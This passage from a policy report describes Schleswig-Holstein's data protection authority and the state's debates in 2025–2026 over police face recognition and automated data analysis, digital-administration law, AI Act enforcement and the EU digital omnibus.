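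The banks stopped the project after another state's data protection authority issued a warning, so no customer received an advertisement. The ULD still fined them because they had no valid consent or other legal basis for the analysis already carried out. An organisation can break the law while developing a model, even if it never uses the result. The fines went to the banks, although an outside company had built the models. Both points are relevant to public offices that want to train AI on old files, although they are less likely to be fined.

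### What manufacturers should answer for

The banks had chosen to hand over the data. Hansen's authority is more concerned about organisations that want to follow the law but depend on a manufacturer to do so. It now calls the GDPR's exclusion of manufacturers, which it had already criticised in 2019, a basic flaw, because the product a controller buys fixes much of the system's design. Lawmakers had hoped the market would produce suitable products, but the ULD says it has not. Even controllers who ask detailed questions struggle to get the information they need.

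In November 2022 the Data Protection Conference found that the material then available was not enough for controllers to prove they were using Microsoft 365, the online version of Microsoft's office software, lawfully. The ULD reports that a working group had held 14 meetings with Microsoft, each several hours long, and written a 58-page report. Several authorities later published advice for users, mostly that each customer should demand contract changes and better product documentation from Microsoft. A small town has little chance of getting Microsoft to agree.

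The ULD wants the GDPR to place design duties on manufacturers, as the AI Act does for providers of AI systems and the Cyber Resilience Act does for manufacturers of connectable products. The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027, requires manufacturers to build in security, limit data processing to what the product needs and document how they have done so. Similar duties in the GDPR would give controllers standardised information for their records and impact assessments. Germany's federal and state governments have agreed to argue for such duties at EU level.

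One objection is that a manufacturer cannot know how customers will use its product. An office can use the same language model to suggest names for a school festival or to summarise a child protection file, and only the office knows why it needs the data and which law allows it to use them. Manufacturers would also face more paperwork, which would burden small firms most. The ULD expects little extra work for manufacturers that already have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, but documents written to prove security will not cover every data protection question. Offices might also trust a manufacturer's assurances too readily. The ULD warns that a security feature can be unlawful in some configurations, for example if it intrudes on employees' rights.

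These are good reasons to limit manufacturers' duties, but they don't justify having none. A manufacturer can say where its product sends data, how long it stores the data and what it used to train a model. The office can then take responsibility for its purpose and legal basis for using the product, and for the settings it chooses.

### Open-source software and the e-mail fault

The state government's open-source strategy, which Hansen supports, addresses part of the problem without requiring EU action. Public bodies can inspect open-source software, and they usually have alternatives if a supplier changes its terms or moves everything to the cloud. The benefit is smaller for AI. An office can run a freely available language model on its own servers and keep its files there, but it may still not know whose data the developer used to train the model.

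Changing software also carries risks. In 2025 the state replaced its employees' e-mail program and the servers behind it at the same time. The switch sometimes took longer than usual and delayed access to e-mails, and a configuration error briefly made messages visible in the wrong mailboxes. Individual authorities also have to replace small databases that depend on Microsoft Office, since the state cannot do this centrally.

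The ULD still supports the strategy and points out that any change of software can cause errors, whether or not the new product is open source. Access to the source code could not have prevented this error, because the mistake was in the settings. The public body would remain responsible for those settings even if the GDPR bound manufacturers.

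## New laws on police data analysis, administration and AI supervision, 2025 to 2026

While the ULD was advising offices on language models in 2025, the state's interior ministry was drafting a police bill that would allow far more intrusive uses of AI. The police could recognise faces in public places, search the internet for a face and analyse large stores of data automatically. The bill reached the Landtag in spring 2026 as paper 20/4284. In the same period, the state government proposed new rules for digital administration, and Germany had to decide who would enforce the EU's AI Act.

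### Face recognition and automated data analysis

Face recognition software converts a picture of a face into a series of numbers called a template. It compares this template with stored ones and reports a match if two are similar enough. For real-time identification, the software compares everyone who walks past a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. Because hardly anyone in a crowd is on the list, even a low error rate can produce many false alerts. If 50,000 people passed through a station in a day and the software wrongly matched one in a thousand, officers would receive about 50 false alerts.

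The police could also use a picture of an unknown person to search the internet for the same face. *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Verbändebeteiligung* (2026), a joint statement by several associations on similar federal bills, mentions the face search engine PimEyes as an example. Such a search engine relies on a database of faces its operator has already collected. The AI Act bans AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, so it is hard to see how the police could search widely without relying on something the act forbids.

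Automated data analysis links records that the police keep in separate systems. An officer who enters a phone number might learn that it belongs to a woman who witnessed a burglary, once reported a neighbour and owns a car seen near a demonstration. She gave the police her number so that they could call her back, but the analysis uses it for another purpose and may make her look suspicious.

In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the rules on police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg violated the constitution. The more data the police combine and the more freely the software can search it, the stronger the reason they need. Far-reaching analysis requires at least a sufficiently specific danger to a particularly important interest, such as someone's life or liberty. A legislature may set a lower threshold if it limits the data and the methods.

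Hesse rewrote its provision, which is before the court again. In *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, submitted to the court for Germany's best-known hackers' association, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) discuss vague legal rules, the difficulty of auditing the software and avoidable dependence on suppliers. The Data Protection Conference passed a resolution on police data analysis in September 2025, while Schleswig-Holstein's bill was still being developed.

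### Knife attacks and the question of proportionality

The Landtag first debated the police bill on 6 May 2026 and referred it to the interior committee. Schwarzbeck (2026) reports in *„Wie aus einem dystopischen Science-Fiction-Film“*, an article on the digital rights news site netzpolitik.org, that the government justified the bill by pointing to a rise in knife attacks. The interior minister, Magdalena Finke of the Christian Democrats, said the government had weighed every measure with the greatest care. She did not want to buy Palantir's software, the best-known product for police data analysis. She planned a joint tender with North Rhine-Westphalia and preferred a European product. Jan Kürschner, the interior spokesman of the Greens, who govern with the Christian Democrats, suggested a supplier from Schleswig-Holstein and an open-source licence.

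Both ideas fit Hansen's call for digital sovereignty, but the witness's phone number would still turn up in the search.

When the ministry consulted the ULD on its draft, the ULD replied that the ministry had not shown why the police needed such far-reaching powers. It also pointed out that the measures regularly affect large numbers of people, most of whom have given the police no cause to act and are affected by chance. Schwarzbeck reports that the ULD found it unclear how the measures would help against knife attacks. It considered the justification for the two most serious powers, real-time identification and automated data analysis, especially abstract.

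This is a strong objection, because face recognition can't pick out an attacker who isn't already on a list, and software that analyses behaviour might notice a fight only once it has begun. The government could answer that the police knew some attackers beforehand and might have found them in time, but it would need to say how many such cases there were and what the cameras would have changed.

The bill would also allow video surveillance in more places. At present the police may film a crime hotspot if, for example, there is a danger to life, limb or liberty. Under the bill, any danger to public safety would be enough. The police could also install cameras where they merely expect administrative offences "of considerable importance", which German law punishes with a fine but does not treat as crimes.

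The ULD asked the government to allow video surveillance only where particularly important interests are in danger, and to raise the thresholds for the seriousness and frequency of offences. Florian Becker, a law professor in Kiel, argued that automated behaviour analysis multiplies what the police can observe, because the software marks suspicious situations for them. The bill would put cameras in more places and also make each one more intrusive, partly by letting the police follow a person from camera to camera.

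The AI Act allows the police to use real-time biometric identification in public only for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people, averting an imminent threat to life or locating suspects of certain serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and a national law must permit it. Schleswig-Holstein's IT Deployment Act also bans mass biometric identification at assemblies and events, but it is an ordinary state law, so the state parliament can make an exception in another law.

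The activist group freiheitsfoo (2026) objected that the bill leaves precise rules on face recognition and data analysis to administrative regulations. Under the 2023 judgment, parliament must settle the essential limits itself but may leave details to the administration. The distinction matters because a ministry can usually change its own regulations without asking parliament.

The Social Democrats, the Free Democrats and the SSW criticised the bill in the first debate. In its speech, *Der demokratische Rechtsstaat sperrt keine unliebsamen Personen ein*, the SSW objected to both real-time and retrospective identification and said the government had not considered the extra work for the courts. Birte Glißmann of the Christian Democrats said the state was becoming safer but that some people did not feel safe. That is a weak reason for face recognition, even if it is a reason for more cameras,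 because passers-by can't tell whether a camera recognises faces.

### AI cameras for drivers

In July 2026, while the interior committee was waiting for written opinions from experts, the coalition proposed an amendment to give the police further powers. According to *Schwarz-Grün will dich beim Autofahren filmen* (Schwarzbeck, 2026), it would allow the police to film drivers through the windscreen and have software check whether they are holding a phone or another electronic device. If the software detects an offence, the police could use the pictures to read the number plate and identify the driver.

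The police would have to film openly and decide beforehand where and for how long. They could film permanently on stretches of road with especially many offences. The coalition hopes that drivers will follow the rules more often and that this will save lives. In its explanation, it admits that the cameras would film people who had given no cause for it, which the ULD had criticised in the original bill.

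The purpose here is narrower than that of face recognition in a town square, and the software's task is simple. Much depends on what happens to the pictures of drivers who have done nothing wrong, and on how easily the police can correct a mistake. The ULD has found a problem with owi21, a program that many authorities in the state use to process administrative offences. In the version the ULD examined, staff could not manually delete a whole case or even a single wrong entry. The software deleted records automatically six months after proceedings ended.

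The ULD told the authorities that a missing software function doesn't justify refusing a valid deletion request, and that they should not use a program that prevents lawful deletion. If a camera mistook a driver's sandwich for a phone and the case were entered into such a program, the driver could be entitled to have the record deleted and still have to wait for it.

The amendment would also drop the original bill's requirement that the government include automated data analysis in its reports to parliament on especially intrusive measures. For covert measures such as telephone surveillance, existing police law requires the police to inform the Landtag and the ULD to check a sample at least every two years. The ULD's checks are slow. In 2025 the police gave it an overview of the measures from 2023, from which the ULD selected a sample to examine in 2026. Reports to parliament would not replace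 such checks, but they would at least let members ask about any increase in police use of the software from the previous year.

In another ULD case, a police directorate had passed information from administrative offence proceedings to an officer's superior, who wanted to assess whether the officer had breached his duties. The ULD found that the directorate was allowed to use the information this way, but reprimanded it because the file did not show whether anyone had checked the legal conditions beforehand. Automated analysis would use thousands of records for a new purpose in one search, so the police would need to record the reason for the search and the sources it covered.

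The coalition had not finished the bill by autumn. In *Grünen-Politiker über Polizeigesetzpläne*, an interview with Geißlinger (2026) dated 6 October, Kürschner responded to a working group of his own party that had warned the bill paved the way to a surveillance state. He rejected that judgment but said the face recognition rules went too far and that he wanted a better solution. Five months after the first reading, the ULD's objections to face recognition therefore had some support within the coalition.

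The ULD has changed a police bill before, when the Landtag extended electronic ankle tags to people who threaten domestic violence in 2025. At the ULD's suggestion, victims who carry a tracking device can withdraw their consent at any time. It also prevented the police from using victims' location data to prosecute other crimes. That bill had a clear purpose and identifiable people to protect, which made it easier to agree on limits.

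### The domestic intelligence service

The state's domestic intelligence service, the Verfassungsschutz, watches people and groups it suspects of working against the constitution. In 2025 the state government presented a complete reform of the law governing the service, to adapt it to recent judgments of the Federal Constitutional Court and to what the government saw as the service's changed needs.

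The ULD welcomed the plan to update the data protection rules. Since 2018 the service had worked under a confusing set of references to individual provisions of state and federal law, which did not adequately cover the ULD's tasks and powers or people's right to complain to it. The ULD said this had not hurt its inspections, but it wanted a clear rule.

The ULD obtained some improvements before the bill went to parliament. It intended to raise the important questions that remained open in the Landtag, including the plan to let the service analyse data automatically with AI.

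The Landtag passed the reform on 7 October 2026. The domestic intelligence service may now analyse more data, look into bank accounts and put homes under surveillance, subject to new rules and parliamentary control, according to n-tv's *Landtag gibt Verfassungsschützern mehr Rechte* (2026). The plan included the use of AI and stricter parliamentary control, according to n-tv's preview from the same day, *Mehr Rechte für Verfassungsschützer im Norden* (2026).

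Outside control matters more for the service than for other parts of the administration because people rarely learn that it has a file on them, so few can complain. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, and the GDPR does not cover national security, so limits on the service's AI must come mainly from German law. Parliamentary control helps, but members of parliament usually lack the time and technical training to test whether software links the wrong people.

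### The Digitalisation Acceleration Act

The second dispute concerns ordinary administration. The state government informed the Landtag of its planned Digitalisation Acceleration Act in October 2025 and introduced the bill in March 2026. It argued that outdated formal requirements were slowing down digital procedures and that offices left much of their data unused because rules were missing or unclear. It chose to change several laws in one bill because separate bills would have taken longer.

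The bill replaces the state's 2009 e-government act but keeps the 2022 IT Deployment Act in amended form, referring to it by a new name, the "Künstliche-Intelligenz-Einsatz-Gesetz" (AI Deployment Act). The new name makes it clearer to officials which systems the act is about, though what an office must do depends on the act's definition and duties.

Offices would also have to observe section 1(2) of the 2022 AI Deployment Act when they implement the new e-government act. This is useful because an office can automate a procedure without being sure whether its software counts as AI. An office with an AI system would still have to classify it twice, by how independently it works under the 2022 act and mainly by what the office uses it for under the EU's AI Act.

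Another article of the bill amends the state data protection act, which parliament had left unrevised in 2025.

The largest change for residents is the "once-only" principle, under which people should not have to give the administration the same information repeatedly. Someone who applies for a benefit online could choose between uploading a document and letting the office fetch it electronically from another authority. The office may fetch the document only if it needs it for its task and would be allowed to ask the applicant for it. The requesting office is responsible for the lawfulness of the request. The authorities must encrypt the transfer and log it so that someone can check later whether it was lawful.

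These are sensible safeguards, but they do not guarantee that the data are correct. A parent who uploads an income statement can notice that it is out of date, but if the office fetches it automatically, she may not see the mistake until she receives the decision. The risk grows if software then sorts or decides the application, because employees may not look at the figure either. Applicants should therefore be able to see the data the office has fetched before it makes a decision.

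The bill would also make it mandatory to use an online account for dealings with the administration, with exceptions. According to the government's explanation, people with a valid exception must not be disadvantaged and must keep equal access to public services. The government expects more work throughout the administration at first and savings later. Towns could use the state's central services, which the government thinks might eliminate their extra work in some cases. That would help small towns, but they would depend on the state's technical choices while remaining responsible for the decisions they make using those services.

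In April 2026 a Landtag committee asked outside organisations for written opinions. Digitalcourage is a German association that campaigns for privacy and civil rights and often opposes data collection. Its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung* (2026) nevertheless supports the government's aim of a faster, simpler and more digital administration that people and companies trust more. This suggests that the argument is over how offices exchange and use data, not over whether they should digitalise their procedures.

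### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the makers of AI systems and on the offices that use them. A market surveillance authority enforces these duties and can demand documents from a maker and, if necessary, require it to correct a system or take it off the market. The ULD has no comparable power over makers under the GDPR, so the choice of market surveillance authority matters a great deal to a small town.

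EU countries had to name their supervisory authorities under the AI Act by 2 August 2025, but Germany missed the deadline. A federal draft law of September 2025 would give the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications, energy and other networks. When the ULD completed its 2026 report, it was still undecided who would supervise AI in the states, though the ULD keeps its GDPR role either way.

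If a police program wrongly linked a witness to a gang, the market surveillance authority could ask the maker how it tested the program and how often the program makes such mistakes. The ULD would ask whether the police were allowed to enter the witness's data. One authority with both powers could trace the mistake from the police file back to the maker.

The Data Protection Conference asked for the market surveillance role in May 2024. For sensitive fields such as law enforcement, migration and justice, the AI Act already requires each country to give this role either to its data protection authorities or to other bodies that meet the same conditions of independence. Without that independence, a state government would be checking its own police. Most AI systems that public offices use on individual cases also process personal data, so if another authority had the role, both would often examine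 the same system and might reach different conclusions.

Manufacturers have reason to prefer a single federal authority, because a company that sells the same product in all sixteen states could otherwise face a different safety assessment in each. Testing products also requires skills that a data protection authority may lack, and the AI Act covers systems that don't use personal data, such as software that controls a water supply. The ULD, which already starts few audits of its own, would need more staff.

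The arguments support dividing the work between a federal authority and the ULD. The federal authority is better placed to test products sold throughout Germany. The ULD has the stronger claim to supervise systems that the police, ministries and towns of Schleswig-Holstein use, because it knows these offices and is independent of the state government. It would need additional posts to do this, and the two authorities would have to share their findings.

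### The EU's digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several EU digital laws. It would postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and amend the GDPR.

One proposed amendment would change the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. The Commission argues that this follows recent rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. The ULD criticises the new definition as too narrow.

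A district that wants to help develop an AI system might replace the names in its youth welfare files with codes, keep the key and give the files to a software company. The files would remain personal data for the district. The company would decide for itself whether it could identify anyone. It could argue that it can't, and that the GDPR therefore does not apply to it. It might then refuse to tell a mother what it holds about her child. This would be risky, given the warning from the ULD's IT laboratory about pseudonymised data.

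Data that identify nobody should be easier to use, and the strictest rules can discourage harmless research. But a company can become able to identify people when it buys another dataset or a better model. If a rule depends on this ability, someone outside the company needs to check it, but under the proposal the supervisory authority might first have to prove that the GDPR applies.

The omnibus would also make it clearer that companies can rely on their "legitimate interests" to develop and operate AI with personal data, unless people's own interests outweigh them. Public authorities can't use this legal basis when they carry out their tasks. A town that wants to train a system on old applications would still need a law that allows it, so this change would help the town's software supplier more than the town.

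The data protection authorities also want to change the GDPR, and in December 2025 their Data Protection Conference passed a resolution calling for AI-specific amendments. Its members and the Commission therefore agree that the GDPR, adopted in 2016, does not deal adequately with AI. The ULD thinks a good reform would also place duties on manufacturers.
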